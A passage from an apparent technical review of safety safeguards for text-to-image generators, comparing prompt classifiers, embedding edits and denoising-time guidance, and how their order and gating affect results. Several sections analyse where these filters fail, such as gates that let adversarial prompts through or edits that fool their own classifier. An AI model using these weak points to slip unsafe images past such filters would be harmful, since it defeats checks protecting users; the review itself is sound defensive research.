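and y is also about 0.26. The extra nudity would then come from prompts on which the classifier was wrong, as Xie and colleagues suggest, but the wrong verdict would do harm only because the suffix had disappeared. If the edit also wasted some of its changes on suffix vectors, y would be smaller still.

A value of 0.26 is rather low for a suffix trained to bring harmful prompts below the threshold. If nearly all of these prompts had passed and the suffix had then disappeared, the total would be much closer to 659. But the team doesn't report how many verdicts the suffix changed, so the true share may be that low.

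An altered suffix seems somewhat more likely, because it requires only an edit that acts on the longer embedding, which is what the listing describes up to its last step. A missing suffix requires a program that differs from the listing in one respect and matches it in another. But the total is consistent with either, and both could have happened.

### Experiments that would settle it

The most informative record would include the classifier's verdict on each prompt before and after the system adds the suffix, and the detections in the resulting image. The additional nudity should be in images from prompts that the classifier still flagged if the suffix was altered, but much of it should be in images from prompts that passed if the suffix was missing. The 201 detections are a total over 4,703 images, so they cannot show which prompts the nudity came from.

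A list of the edited positions would show whether the edit changed the suffix. If it changed only prompt vectors, an altered suffix can't be the explanation. If most of the changes were to the suffix, the edit left the harmful words largely unchanged.

An even better test would be to run Suffix-then-Modify again with the suffix protected, which only requires excluding the 20 suffix positions from the edit's selection. The total should fall to around 38 or 47 if the edit's alteration of the suffix was the cause, but it would not fall that far if the suffix never reached the generator.

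An even simpler run would set the threshold so high that the edit never starts. The total should then be about 38 if the suffix reaches the generator and about 659 if it doesn't. Jing and colleagues measured 0.58 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a server with two consumer graphics cards. At that speed, either run would take about 45 minutes for the 4,703 images. All the versions should run on the same machine so that hardware differences don't affect the comparison between orders.

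One more version would test misinterpretation directly. It would attach the suffix first but give the classifier only the original prompt, as PromptSafe does, and still let the edit change suffix vectors. If the total stayed near 201, the classifier's exposure to the suffix could not be the cause.

### How far the result reaches

Xie and colleagues report one total for each order, from one model and one kind of content. A single run is limited evidence because the initial noise affects whether unwanted content appears. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested models that had undergone concept erasure meant to remove nudity. They took prompts that produced an image without nudity under the benchmark's fixed seed, then changed only the initial noise. Nudity appeared in up to 55% of the new images, depending on the erasure method. They did not test embedding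 edits or suffixes, but I2P also supplies one seed per prompt, so the PromptSan totals could also change with new noise.

The gap of 154 detections between the orders is probably too large to be an accident of this sort. The totals for the unprotected model in *MACE* and in the PromptSan paper differ by only 84, even though they come from different laboratories. If detections were independent, the standard deviation of the difference between 47 and 201 would be about 16. The true standard deviation is higher because one image can produce several detections, but even if it were about 32, the gap would be almost five standard deviations. New noise would probably change the size of the gap but not reverse it.

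However, new noise would not show whether the result depends on this particular suffix. The team trained suffixes with several settings but reports each order only once. It does not state which settings the combinations used, or whether they began partway through denoising, as the single methods did. If Suffix-then-Modify started later, both safeguards would be weaker and the total would rise for a reason unrelated to order.

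Detector errors are a smaller concern. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that a nudity detector was right only 74.68% to 78.31% of the time, depending on the dataset, with both missed and false detections. Errors of this size make the absolute totals unreliable, but they could produce the gap between the orders only if the detector erred very differently on two sets of images made from the same prompts.

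It matters more that the test of the two orders measures only nudity. Xie and colleagues want to combine the methods partly because one of them may miss prompts that mix several harmful concepts. A prompt that is both violent and sexual might need two suffixes, each affecting the classifier for the other kind of harm. The gap might also differ on newer image generators.

There are also no FID or CLIP scores for either combination, so we don't know how the combinations affect harmless requests. This is a serious gap because both listings attach the suffix to every prompt. Jing and colleagues found that removing PromptSafe's gate and applying its learned vectors at full strength lowered the CLIP score from 26.34 to 22.55. If the PromptSan suffix had a similar effect, Modify-then-Suffix would alter many harmless images while removing no more nudity than the suffix does alone.

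## Classify first, edit second, check third: InGuard and other gated systems

Alibaba's InGuard grades every prompt before anything edits it, unlike Suffix-then-Modify, whose text classifier scores an embedding that another safeguard has already changed. The grade determines whether InGuard blocks the prompt, edits its embedding or leaves it unchanged. A second classifier then checks the image while it is being generated.

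### What each stage reads

The text classifier averages the vectors in the prompt embedding. It grades the prompt for pornography and gore, each on a scale from 0 to 5, and checks for five protected characters (Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob). Image generation already requires the embedding, so the classifier adds only 5.8 to 15.8 million parameters. *InGuard* compares the classifier with mE5, a separate text classifier with 282 million parameters, which was less accurate on all three tasks.

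A pornography grade of 3 covers lingerie and strongly suggestive poses, and a grade of 5 covers sexual acts and full nudity. The system blocks grade 5 and sends grades 3 and 4 to its embedding edit, SAGE. For gore, editing starts at grade 2, but blocking starts at a grade that depends on the image generator, which is 5 for Z-Image-Turbo, 4 for FLUX.2-klein and Tencent's HunyuanImage-2.1, and 2 for Qwen-Image-2512 and InternVL-U. With the last two, the system therefore blocks every gore prompt that would otherwise go to SAGE. If a prompt's only problem is a protected character, the system edits it and never blocks it.

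| Stage | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Unedited prompt embedding | Block the prompt, send it to SAGE or pass it |
| SAGE | Unedited prompt embedding and the classifier's grades | Change the vectors of the user's words |
| Latent detector | Estimate of the final latent, midway through denoising | Stop generation |

The latent detector uses neither the embedding nor the grades. An embedding edit can affect its result only by changing the image, so the detector can catch a failed edit. It also checks images generated from prompts that the text classifier graded as harmless, so it can catch some of that classifier's mistakes.

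The five generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and rate at which the latent should move from noise toward the image. Time t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean latent. From the current latent xₜ and the predicted velocity v, the system estimates the clean latent as

x₁ ≈ xₜ + (1 − t) · v

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.10 at t = 0.4 and its velocity is 0.50. The estimate for that number is 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.40. Computing the estimate takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already predicted v for that step. With Z-Image-Turbo, the estimate shows a recognisable scene by the third or fourth step, when the latent still looks like noise.

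The detector runs once, after 44 to 50% of the denoising steps, so stopping there skips at least half of them. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false detections, was 0.26 to 1.71 points lower than that of a similar classifier applied to finished images.

### How SAGE edits a risky prompt

SAGE uses a list of 34 concepts in English and Chinese, of which 13 relate to pornography, 11 to gore and two to each protected character. The classifier's grades determine which concepts apply to each prompt. A prompt about Elsa activates only the two Elsa concepts, unless it also has a pornography or gore grade above 0.

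To find the words responsible, SAGE replaces the user's tokens one at a time, encodes the prompt again after each replacement and averages the resulting vectors. It then measures how much of this average lies outside the directions of the selected concepts. If replacing a token makes this part larger than usual, the token probably carried some of the unwanted meaning. The token's score rᵢ is its measurement divided by the mean for the other tokens, so a typical score is about 1. *InGuard* treats the score as a heuristic because replacing one word also changes the vectors of the others.

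SAFREE, an earlier embedding edit, uses a hard threshold, so it edits a token fully or not at all. SAGE blends the original vector pᵢ with a version p̂ᵢ from which it has removed the concepts, using two projections in a fixed order:

bᵢ = σ((rᵢ − 1 − α) / τ)

p̃ᵢ = (1 − bᵢ) · pᵢ + bᵢ · p̂ᵢ

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The parameter α shifts the threshold, and τ controls how gradual the change is. SAGE uses one value of τ above the threshold and another below it.

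In a hypothetical prompt, let α = 0.01, with τ = 0.01 above the threshold and τ = 0.02 below it. If "lingerie" scores 1.04, then b = σ(3) = 0.95 and SAGE replaces its vector almost completely. If "beach" scores 0.99, then b = σ(−1) = 0.27 and SAGE moves its vector about a quarter of the way toward its replacement.

Soft blending therefore changes harmless words too. For FLUX.2-klein, the developers set α to 0, so a token with a score of exactly 1 moves halfway to its edited version. For protected characters on Z-Image-Turbo and Qwen-Image-2512, α is −0.05, so even tokens that score slightly below 1 are over the threshold. The results show less damage to harmless images than one might expect from these settings.

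### Results on five models

The Alibaba team ran its 10,000 test prompts through each generator with no safeguards, with InGuard, and with two outside filters. One filter, mE5, checked the prompt, and the other checked the finished image. The first column of results shows how many of the unsafe images from flagged prompts SAGE made safe on its own.

| Model | Made safe by SAGE alone | Safety, no safeguards | Safety, outside filters | Safety, InGuard | Benign disturbance, outside filters | Benign disturbance, InGuard |
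|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 67.0% | 50.97% | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 55.9% | 47.66% | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 29.9% | 44.26% | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 67.6% | 56.72% | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 54.1% | 48.24% | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

SAGE did better than SAFREE on every model, by 8.5 to 24.9 points, but it still failed on about a third of the unsafe images with the best two models and on 70% with HunyuanImage-2.1. The complete system reaches about 98% safety because the safety rate counts a blocked request as safe, which means a system that refused every request would score 100%.

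The table roughly shows how much InGuard depends on refusals. With HunyuanImage-2.1, InGuard prevented at least 96% of the unsafe images. SAGE could have made at most 30% of them safe, so InGuard must have refused at least two thirds of these requests. The same calculation for FLUX.2-klein gives at least 29%.

The latent detector alone could probably account for most of the safety rate. In separate tests, it caught 95.6% of unsafe images from Z-Image-Turbo, 91.2% from FLUX.2-klein and 90.9% from InternVL-U. If it did equally well on the 10,000 test prompts with no other safeguard, the safety rates would be about 97.8%, 96.2% and 95.3%. The text classifier and SAGE would then add 0.4 to 2.8 points. They have more effect on what the user receives and on how much computation the system uses before refusing a request.

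The large fall in benign disturbance has more than one possible cause. The outside text classifier blocked prompts at pornography grade 3 and above, whereas InGuard blocked them only at grade 5, so some of the improvement may come from a more lenient rule. The outside classifier also wrongly flagged and refused 8.0% of harmless prompts, which would account for most of its 9.3 to 10.6% disturbance. InGuard's classifier wrongly flagged 3.8 to 6.6%, but many of these prompts went to SAGE and still produced an image. When the team applied SAGE to harmless prompts that the classifier had flagged, only 1.2 to 7.5% of the images stopped matching the prompt.

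That last result weakens the case for a gate in front of SAGE. If SAGE behaved similarly on all harmless prompts, running it without a gate would spoil perhaps 1 to 8% of them. Saving computation may be the better reason for the gate, since SAGE encodes the prompt again for every token the user wrote.

Benign disturbance also covers only requests for which both the prompt and the unguarded image are safe, which leaves out many people who might notice the safeguards. A prompt for a lingerie photograph is graded risky, so it doesn't count even if the image would have been acceptable. The classifier flagged 35 to 47% of all requests that produced a safe image without safeguards. Most of the flagged requests presumably had risky prompts, and the disturbance figures don't measure how many of those ended in a refusal or a changed image.

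The team did not test the stages in another order, and *InGuard* acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate what each one contributes. SAGE uses the classifier's grades to select its concepts, so if it went first, it would have to use all 34 on every prompt. If the classifier then graded the edited embedding, some explicit prompts that InGuard now blocks would probably get lower grades and go on to generation. The latent detector would catch most of the resulting unsafe images, so the safety rate might fall only slightly, but more requests would go through half of the denoising before the system refused them.

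### What a gate saves

Qi and colleagues did test a gate and an edit separately. Their SafeGuider passes any prompt with a safety score above 0.5 and edits the rest by searching for tokens to delete. The search keeps the six best candidates at each round. The target is a safety score of at least 0.8, with the shortened prompt's end-marker vector still similar to the original's. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 2,000 everyday captions as harmless prompts and I2P's sexual prompts as harmful ones.

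| Configuration | Seconds per prompt | CLIP score, harmless prompts | Harmful prompts that still yield an image | Nudity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.98 | 28.41 | 100% | |
| Recognition only | 65.02 | 28.35 | 5.48% | |
| Edit only | 87.60 | 28.29 | 100% | 83.72% |
| Recognition, then edit | 76.85 | 28.41 | 100% | 83.33% |

Adding the gate to the edit saved almost 11 seconds per prompt and brought the CLIP score back to that of the unprotected model, but it also reduced nudity removal by 0.39 points. With recognition only, the system refuses flagged prompts, so nearly all users with harmful prompts get a black image instead of a safe alternative. These results favour gating, although the gain in image quality is small because the ungated edit did little damage. The time saved depends on how many prompts are harmful. Jing and colleagues measured 6.25 seconds per image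 for SafeGuider on their own machine, more than ten times as long as for the unprotected model.

PromptSafe uses a soft gate, which scales the learned vector by the prompt's toxicity score. Harmless prompts scored 0.07 on average, so a typical one gets the vector at 7% of full strength. Even at a score of 0, the system adds a vector of zeros, which takes a little attention away from the prompt, whereas a hard gate would leave the embedding unchanged.

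Removing this gate lowered the CLIP score far more than removing SafeGuider's did, and Jing and colleagues report that it also led to more unsafe images. That increase is odd, because a harmful prompt with a typical score of 0.99 gets nearly the same vector with or without the gate. They don't explain the increase, and it may be random, so it is weak evidence that a gate improves safety.

The effect of a gate on image quality is clearest in VESFlow, a safeguard that acts during denoising. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) introduces it for flow-matching models that need only a few steps. At each step, VESFlow estimates the finished image, scores it with an image classifier and changes the velocity to lower the score. Its gate compares the prompt's CLIP embedding with those of a fixed list of unsafe words, and the edit runs only if the highest similarity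 is above 0.3.

They generated images from 1,000 harmless captions with a four-step model, which had an FID of 59.95 without safeguards. These are the results when the edit was allowed to be strongest at the first step:

| Strength of the edit | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID with the gate | 59.89 | 59.97 | 60.13 | 60.19 |
| FID without the gate | 62.03 | 64.23 | 71.90 | 75.83 |

Editing at the first step caused the damage. When the edit skipped that step, FID stayed below 60 even without the gate, but the protection was weaker. In another test of the four-step model, skipping the first step raised the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts, from 6.3% to 26.6%. The gate therefore allows strong edits at the first step without spoiling harmless images.

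At ordinary strength, the gate matters less for quality. On an eight-step version of FLUX, FID was 63.63 without the gate and 62.07 with it, compared with 62.31 for the unprotected model. Prompts that skipped the edit took 0.96 seconds per image instead of 2.16. Choi and Yoon present the gate mainly as a way to avoid unnecessary computation.

### What a gate misses

The main argument against a gate is that a harmful prompt it misses gets no edit. InGuard's text classifier missed 1.2 to 4.9% of the prompts that produced unsafe images, but about 11% for gore on HunyuanImage-2.1 and InternVL-U. SafeGuider's miss rate ranged from 0.01% to 5.48% and was highest for the sexual prompts in I2P.

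Choi and Yoon show how quickly protection can disappear as a gate lets more prompts through. On the eight-step FLUX model, they varied the similarity a prompt needed before the edit would run:

| Gate threshold | 0 to 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 26.6% | 31.6% | 35.4% | 54.4% |

Without safeguards, the rate was 64.6%. In this test, a threshold of 0.30 gave the same result as no gate. However, the test used only 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, which their makers had optimised to resemble nudity in CLIP's embedding space. A euphemistic prompt might be less similar to the listed words and skip the edit at 0.30 too.

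Removing the gate helps only if the edit can detect what the gate missed. In SafeGuider, the same classifier controls the gate and guides the search. When it misclassifies a harmful prompt as safe, it also gives the search little signal to delete the harmful words. This may be why removing the gate recovered only 0.39 points of nudity removal, even though the gate had missed about one harmful prompt in 20. SAGE has a similar limitation, because a prompt with all its grades at 0 activates none of the 34 concepts. VESFlow's gate uses the text, but its edit uses an image classifier, so the edit can still work on a prompt that the gate would miss. Setting the gate's threshold too high therefore reduces protection more in VESFlow than in SafeGuider or SAGE.

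*CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) relies on a single classifier even more heavily. The classifier first estimates the probability that the prompt contains an unwanted concept. If the probability is above 0.5, the system computes how each vector in the embedding affects it and moves the vectors to lower it, with larger changes for the tokens most related to the concept. The system then runs the classifier on the edited embedding and repeats the process until the probability falls to the threshold or it reaches its maximum number of steps. One or two steps are usually enough.

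Checking after every step lets the edit continue until the classifier's score for the concept is low enough, then stop. But as with the PromptSan suffix, a low score is poor evidence that the image will be safe, because the edit was designed to lower that score.

The results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 suggest that this matters in practice. The classifier missed only 0.78% of the harmful prompts from four benchmarks, yet between 1.90% and 4.41% of the prompts in each benchmark still led to nudity. More than half of these failures must therefore have come from prompts that the classifier flagged and the system edited. In most of these cases, the classifier presumably accepted the edited embedding as safe. An image check like InGuard's could have caught some of them.

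Changing the threshold would not help much. Attack success rates were nearly the same at thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, because the classifier gives most harmful prompts a probability close to 1 and the edit quickly brings it close to 0. A prompt that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence would be misclassified at all three thresholds.

The classifier also wrongly flagged 2,154 of 30,000 harmless captions (7.18%). On these, the edit lowered the CLIP score from 31.81 to 30.68, while FID improved slightly. The 1.13-point drop is about as large as the one caused by ESD, a concept erasure method, on the same captions, though Nguyen and Patel consider the effect minimal. Across all 30,000 captions, the score fell by 0.28. The flagged captions account for only about 0.08 of that, and the scores for the rest should not have changed, so the source of the remaining drop of about 0.20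 is unclear.

A soft gate can reduce the harm from a mistaken score. With a hard gate, a prompt that scores just below the threshold gets no edit. When Jing and colleagues attacked PromptSafe's toxicity classifier, its soft gate still gave harmful prompts more than half of the learned vector's strength on average.

InGuard keeps the hard gate and relies on the latent detector to catch what the gate misses. With InternVL-U, the text classifier missed 4.9% of the prompts that led to unsafe images, and the detector missed 9.1% of unsafe images. If their errors were independent, about 0.4% would get past both. The complete system let through 3.6%, so either the same prompts are difficult for both classifiers or most of the remaining unsafe images come from failed SAGE edits that the detector did not catch.

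## An embedding edit before denoising and guidance during it

InGuard's embedding edit, SAGE, applies two projections that SAFREE also uses, but in the opposite order. Their order affects how much unwanted meaning remains, so order can matter within a single embedding edit, before guidance begins.

### Two projections in one edit

A projection replaces a vector with the nearest vector in a chosen set of directions, called a subspace. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) encodes a list of unwanted phrases, such as "Sexual Acts", and uses the resulting vectors to define an unwanted subspace. It also builds a context subspace from averages of the prompt's vectors, leaving one token out of each average. The replacement for a harmful word should contain nothing from the unwanted subspace and should lie in the context subspace so that it still fits the prompt.

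Let U be the projection onto the unwanted subspace and K the projection onto the context subspace. For a token's vector p, the published equations are:

SAGE: p̂ = (1 − U) K p

SAFREE: p̂ = K (1 − U) p

The operation written next to p acts first, so SAGE projects onto the context and then removes the unwanted part. SAFREE does these two steps in the opposite order.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the unwanted direction be (1, 0), the context direction (1, 1) and the token embedding (1, 2).

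| Order | After one projection | After both | Unwanted part left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, then removal (SAGE) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | 0 |
| Removal, then context (SAFREE) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The token started with an unwanted part of 1, so the projection onto the context restores all of it in SAFREE's order. But (1, 1) lies exactly in the context direction, unlike (0, 1.5). Each order fully meets only the requirement it applies last.

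Two projections commute, meaning their order makes no difference, when the context subspace splits into a part inside the unwanted subspace and a part perpendicular to it. If each subspace is a single direction, the two directions must be parallel or perpendicular. Here they are 45° apart, and only the zero vector meets both requirements. If the prompt has more tokens than the list has unwanted phrases, other vectors usually meet both. A method could project straight onto those vectors, but neither SAGE nor SAFREE does.

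In SAFREE's order, how much of the unwanted part returns depends on the angle between the two subspaces. As Yoon and colleagues describe them, the averages all come from the same set of vectors, so the context subspace also contains the harmful word's own vector. If there is a single unwanted direction at an angle θ to the context subspace, a share sin²θ of the unwanted part returns, which is 25% at 30° and 75% at 60°. SAGE encodes the prompt again for every token it replaces, so its context subspace need not contain the harmful word's vector.

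SAFREE still removes a lot of unwanted content. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the projections alone lowered the attack success rate from 98.7% to 41.7% on P4D and from 95.7% to 59.7% on MMA-Diffusion, two sets of adversarial prompts. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the marked tokens with vectors from an empty prompt, the rates were 43.0% and 51.2%. The projections may have left some harmful meaning behind, which would explain why replacement did better on MMA-Diffusion, although an empty vector also removes more of the harmless meaning. SAGE's better results in *InGuard* don't show how much the order contributed, because its edit differs from SAFREE's in several other ways.

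### How long SAFREE's edit lasts

SAGE uses the edited embedding at every denoising step. SAFREE uses it for only t′ steps, rounded to a whole number:

t′ = 10 · σ(1 − cos(p, p̂))

σ is the logistic function, and p and p̂ are the whole embedding before and after projection. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the formula gives between 5 and 9 steps. If the count starts at the beginning of denoising, a run of 50 steps uses the edited embedding for the first 10 to 18% and the original, harmful one for the rest. PromptSan delays its edit, so it uses the original embedding first and the edited one later.

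This rule raised the attack success rate on P4D from 41.7% to 46.1% but slightly improved image quality. SAFREE then adds a safeguard inside the denoising network, which compares the network's features under the edited and original embeddings and weakens some of those that describe the image's overall layout. The safeguard lowered the rate from 46.1% to 38.4% on P4D, but only from 59.8% to 58.5% on MMA-Diffusion. It depends on the earlier edit, because in steps that use the original embedding, the two sets of features are identical and the safeguard has no effect.

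### Subtracting a concept from the whole embedding

Semantic Surgery, the method of Xiong and colleagues, edits every vector in the embedding instead of selected tokens. It takes the direction d from the embedding of an empty prompt to that of the unwanted concept, and measures the cosine α between d and the user's prompt embedding e. It then converts α into a presence score q and subtracts that share of d:

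q = σ((α − β) / γ)

e′ = e − q · d

With β = −0.06 and γ = 0.02, a prompt with α = −0.02 gets a score of 0.88 and loses most of the concept. At α = −0.10, the score is 0.12. Another threshold determines which concepts count as present.

Subtracting fixed amounts from an embedding gives the same result in any order, but overlapping concepts still cause a problem. Removing "gull" and "sparrow" separately, for example, subtracts their shared bird meaning twice. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by encoding the concepts together as one phrase and subtracting the result once.

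The presence score also makes Semantic Surgery sensitive to earlier edits. Suppose SAFREE runs first and lowers α from −0.02 to −0.08. The score falls from 0.88 to 0.27, so Semantic Surgery subtracts far less, or nothing if 0.27 is below the threshold. A weak edit could therefore prevent a stronger one, as it can when a text classifier acts as a gate.

Even after a thorough edit, the denoising network can draw a concept that the embedding no longer contains. Xiong and colleagues call this latent concept persistence. They check the finished image and, if the concept is still there, edit the embedding more strongly and generate again. A safeguard that acts during denoising can respond before the image is finished.

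### Editing again at every step

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, combine the two approaches. Their method, STG, changes the prompt embedding, but it does so during denoising and on the basis of the emerging image. At each active step it works as follows:

1. The denoising network predicts the noise, from which STG estimates the finished image x̂.
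2. A safety function g scores the estimate. For nudity, g is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores.
3. If the estimate is unsafe enough to cross a threshold, STG computes how g would change with each number in the embedding c and moves c in the safer direction: c ← c + η · ∇g(x̂).
4. The network uses the new embedding for the denoising step.

Each edit starts from the embedding the previous one produced, so the edits accumulate. STG acts only in the middle of the run. Na and colleagues give steps 5 to 45 out of 50 as an example, but the condition in their listed algorithm would give steps 10 to 40.

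They also tested the same kind of safety function with the gradient applied to the latent instead of the embedding. On harmless captions, this gave an FID of 26.90 and a CLIP score of 29.97, compared with 22.00 and 31.14 for STG and 23.22 and 31.96 for the unprotected model. Changing the embedding did less damage, probably because the network still generates an image that is likely under some prompt, while changing the latent directly has no such restriction.

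On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, STG raised the share of images without detected nudity from 8% to between 79% and 92%, depending on its settings. SAFREE reached 36%. STG took 24 to 51 seconds to generate a batch of four images and used more than five times as much memory as generation without safeguards, which took 16 seconds.

If another edit runs before denoising, STG starts from the edited embedding. Nothing in its update rule preserves that edit, so the gradient may partly reverse it. The earlier edit can also lower the unsafe score below the threshold, in which case STG doesn't act and the image may be less safe than with STG alone.

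### Adding an edit to guidance

Choi and Yoon tested such combinations in their work on VESFlow, using an eight-step version of FLUX and a four-step model distilled from it. They added Semantic Surgery or SAFREE to STG and to SGF, a guidance method that pushes the estimate of the finished image away from unsafe content. Each cell below gives attack success rates in per cent for no edit / Semantic Surgery / SAFREE.

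| Model and guidance | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps, none | 64.6 / 62.0 / 64.6 | 66.5 / 67.2 / 66.2 | 82.4 / 88.0 / 87.2 |
| Eight steps, STG | 65.8 / 64.6 / 69.6 | 67.5 / 68.5 / 66.0 | 48.8 / 46.0 / 34.4 |
| Eight steps, SGF | 72.2 / 69.6 / 72.2 | 63.2 / 68.2 / 66.0 | 88.4 / 82.4 / 85.2 |
| Four steps, none | 70.9 / 50.6 / 57.0 | 41.7 / 41.5 / 34.0 | 80.8 / 80.8 / 81.6 |
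| Four steps, STG | 67.1 / 65.8 / 51.9 | 40.3 / 39.8 / 32.5 | 76.0 / 76.8 / 76.0 |
| Four steps, SGF | 65.8 / 67.1 / 54.4 | 33.0 / 34.7 / 27.0 | 76.0 / 79.2 / 78.8 |

Choi and Yoon conclude that adding an edit to guidance tends to lower the attack success rate, but the tendency is weak. In 24 comparisons of guidance with and without an edit, the rate was lower with the edit in 13, higher in nine and equal in two. It was lower in eight of the 12 comparisons that used STG, but in only five of the 12 that used SGF.

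SAFREE helped most consistently on the four-step model's nudity tests, where it lowered all four guided rates by 6 to 15 points. It had a similar effect there without guidance, so most of the gain probably comes from the edit itself. The edit also lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from about 0.257 to 0.240.

On the eight-step model's Ring-A-Bell nudity test, STG with SAFREE did worse than either method alone. Choi and Yoon suggest that two changes to the embedding can move it in different directions. But the test has only 79 prompts, and the rates correspond to 55 successful attacks for the combination, 52 for STG and 51 for SAFREE, so the difference could easily be chance. The runs with edits on this model also used a shorter maximum prompt length, which alone changed the unprotected result by one prompt.

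The evidence of interference is stronger on the four-step model. Semantic Surgery alone allowed 40 of the 79 attacks to succeed. Adding STG raised the number to 52, and adding SGF instead raised it to 53. SGF doesn't change the embedding, so conflicting edits to the embedding can't be the whole explanation. On the 400 MMA-Diffusion prompts, neither combination showed a similar loss, only small differences in both directions.

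The opposite happened with violence on the eight-step model. SAFREE alone did slightly worse than no safeguard, yet adding it to STG lowered the attack success rate from 48.8% to 34.4%, or 36 fewer successful attacks out of 250. It is therefore hard to predict how well two methods will work together from how well each works alone.

SGF is also a poor basis for judging combinations on the eight-step model, where SGF alone raised the nudity rate on Ring-A-Bell from 64.6% to 72.2%. Choi and Yoon attribute the increase to the fresh noise that SGF adds after each correction. A short run has too few steps to remove that noise, unlike a long one. Without the added noise, the rate was 60.8%.

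Adding Semantic Surgery made little difference to VESFlow, which corrects the direction of denoising and does not change the embedding. The rate on the same nudity prompts fell from 26.6% to 22.8% with eight steps (three fewer prompts) and from 15.2% to 13.9% with four (one fewer). Combining them could still help, because VESFlow's estimate of a safe direction can become unstable when almost no safe images fit the prompt, and editing the embedding first makes safe images more likely.

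In all these combinations, the edit came before the guidance, so the results show how well the safeguards work together but not whether this order is better than another.

### Why the edits work less well with T5

Without guidance, neither edit had much effect on the eight-step FLUX model, although both work well on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Choi and Yoon attribute this mainly to the text encoder. They edited the T5 embedding, where a word's meaning spreads further into neighbouring words than it does in CLIP, so replacing the vectors of a few harmful words leaves more of their meaning in place.

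Semantic Surgery edits all the vectors, so this spread should matter less to it. Its difficulty is more likely that an unwanted concept can take many directions. Choi and Yoon found that the embeddings of nudity prompts had high and consistent cosine similarities with one another in CLIP, but lower and more varied ones in T5. If the prompts differ this much, a single concept vector will match many of them poorly.

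Harmful prompts can have low similarity to one another and still be easy to tell apart from harmless ones. InGuard's text classifier graded pornography with about 93% accuracy from the averaged embeddings of other language-model encoders. Harmful meaning is therefore still detectable in newer embeddings, even if subtracting one fixed vector does not remove it.

Two other results suggest that the encoder is only part of the explanation. In *InGuard*'s tests, all on models with language-model encoders, SAFREE made 21 to 58% of unsafe images safe. Yoon and colleagues found that SAFREE lowered the attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 3 from 64.6% to 43.0% for Ring-A-Bell and from 52.8% to 16.5% for MMA-Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 3 uses T5 and two CLIP encoders, so edits to the CLIP vectors may account for much of the improvement. FLUX also has a CLIP encoder. If Choi and Yoon left its output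 unedited, some of the harmful meaning could have reached the generator through that encoder.

STG computes a new direction from each image estimate, so it needs no fixed concept vector. In Na and colleagues' violence tests, it raised the share of safe images from 11% to 70% on FLUX and from 12% to 68% on Stable Diffusion 3. However, STG depends on its safety function. In the eight-step nudity tests, NudeNet sometimes failed to detect nudity in the estimates, and STG then returned the same image as the unprotected model.

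### Guidance with only a few steps

Guidance methods often act during only part of the denoising process to protect image quality. SGF's original window is the first 20%, which contains ten steps of a 50-step run but only 0.8 of a step in a four-step run. Choi and Yoon count this as no steps, so they applied SGF to the whole run on the four-step model. A program that selects steps by their start time might still include the first one.

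A wider window does not fully solve the problem. Guidance normally relies on many small corrections, each adjusted for the ones before it. With four steps, each correction must be larger, and a large correction can push the latent away from anything the network has learned to generate.

STG can still work when a run has only four steps. When Na and colleagues applied it to four-step runs of LCM, a fast generator with a CLIP encoder, the share of safe images for violent prompts rose from 2% to 80%, while the CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 30.19 to 29.23. A milder setting reached 52% with a CLIP score of 30.06. STG's window covers the middle of the run, so it includes some steps even when there are only four.

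By contrast, STG lowered the attack success rate for violence only from 80.8% to 76.0% in Choi and Yoon's four-step test. The two teams used different generators and judges of violence, and Choi and Yoon chose settings that preserved image quality. The number of steps alone evidently doesn't determine how well guidance works.

VESFlow deals with short runs by making its largest correction at the start. Time t runs from 1 for noise to 0 for the finished image. The method multiplies each correction by a factor close to t/(1 − t), with a limit near t = 1. In a run of four equal steps with the limit at 0.95, the factors are about 17, 2.9, 1.0 and 0.3. The first step therefore has about 80% of the total weight, if the rest of the formula stays the same from step to step.

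An embedding edit made before denoising affects every step, however few there are, unless the method also limits how long the edit applies. SAFREE adjusts this duration to the prompt but never sets it below five steps, so a four-step run would use the edited embedding throughout for every prompt.

### An edit followed by suppression inside the network

Tan, Wang and Wang (2026), in *DTVI*, tested an embedding edit and a safeguard during denoising, separately and together. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and seven categories of harm, and applied the safeguards to every prompt, with no gate.

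The edit finds a direction for each category by training a linear classifier on harmful prompts. It subtracts the part of the prompt embedding that lies along each direction and restores the embedding's original length. It then moves the embedding away from the average difference between harmful prompts and safe versions of them, such as "a naked woman" and "a clothed woman", and limits the total change to 10% of the embedding's length. The subtractions for all seven categories start from the same embedding, so the order of the categories doesn't matter, but any meaning they share may be subtracted more than once.

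During denoising, DTVI acts on the output of cross-attention. For each step and layer, Tan and colleagues measured the average difference v between the network's features for harmful and safe prompts. When the current features h point toward v, the method changes them as follows for a single category:

h̃ = h − 2 · ⟨h, v⟩ · v

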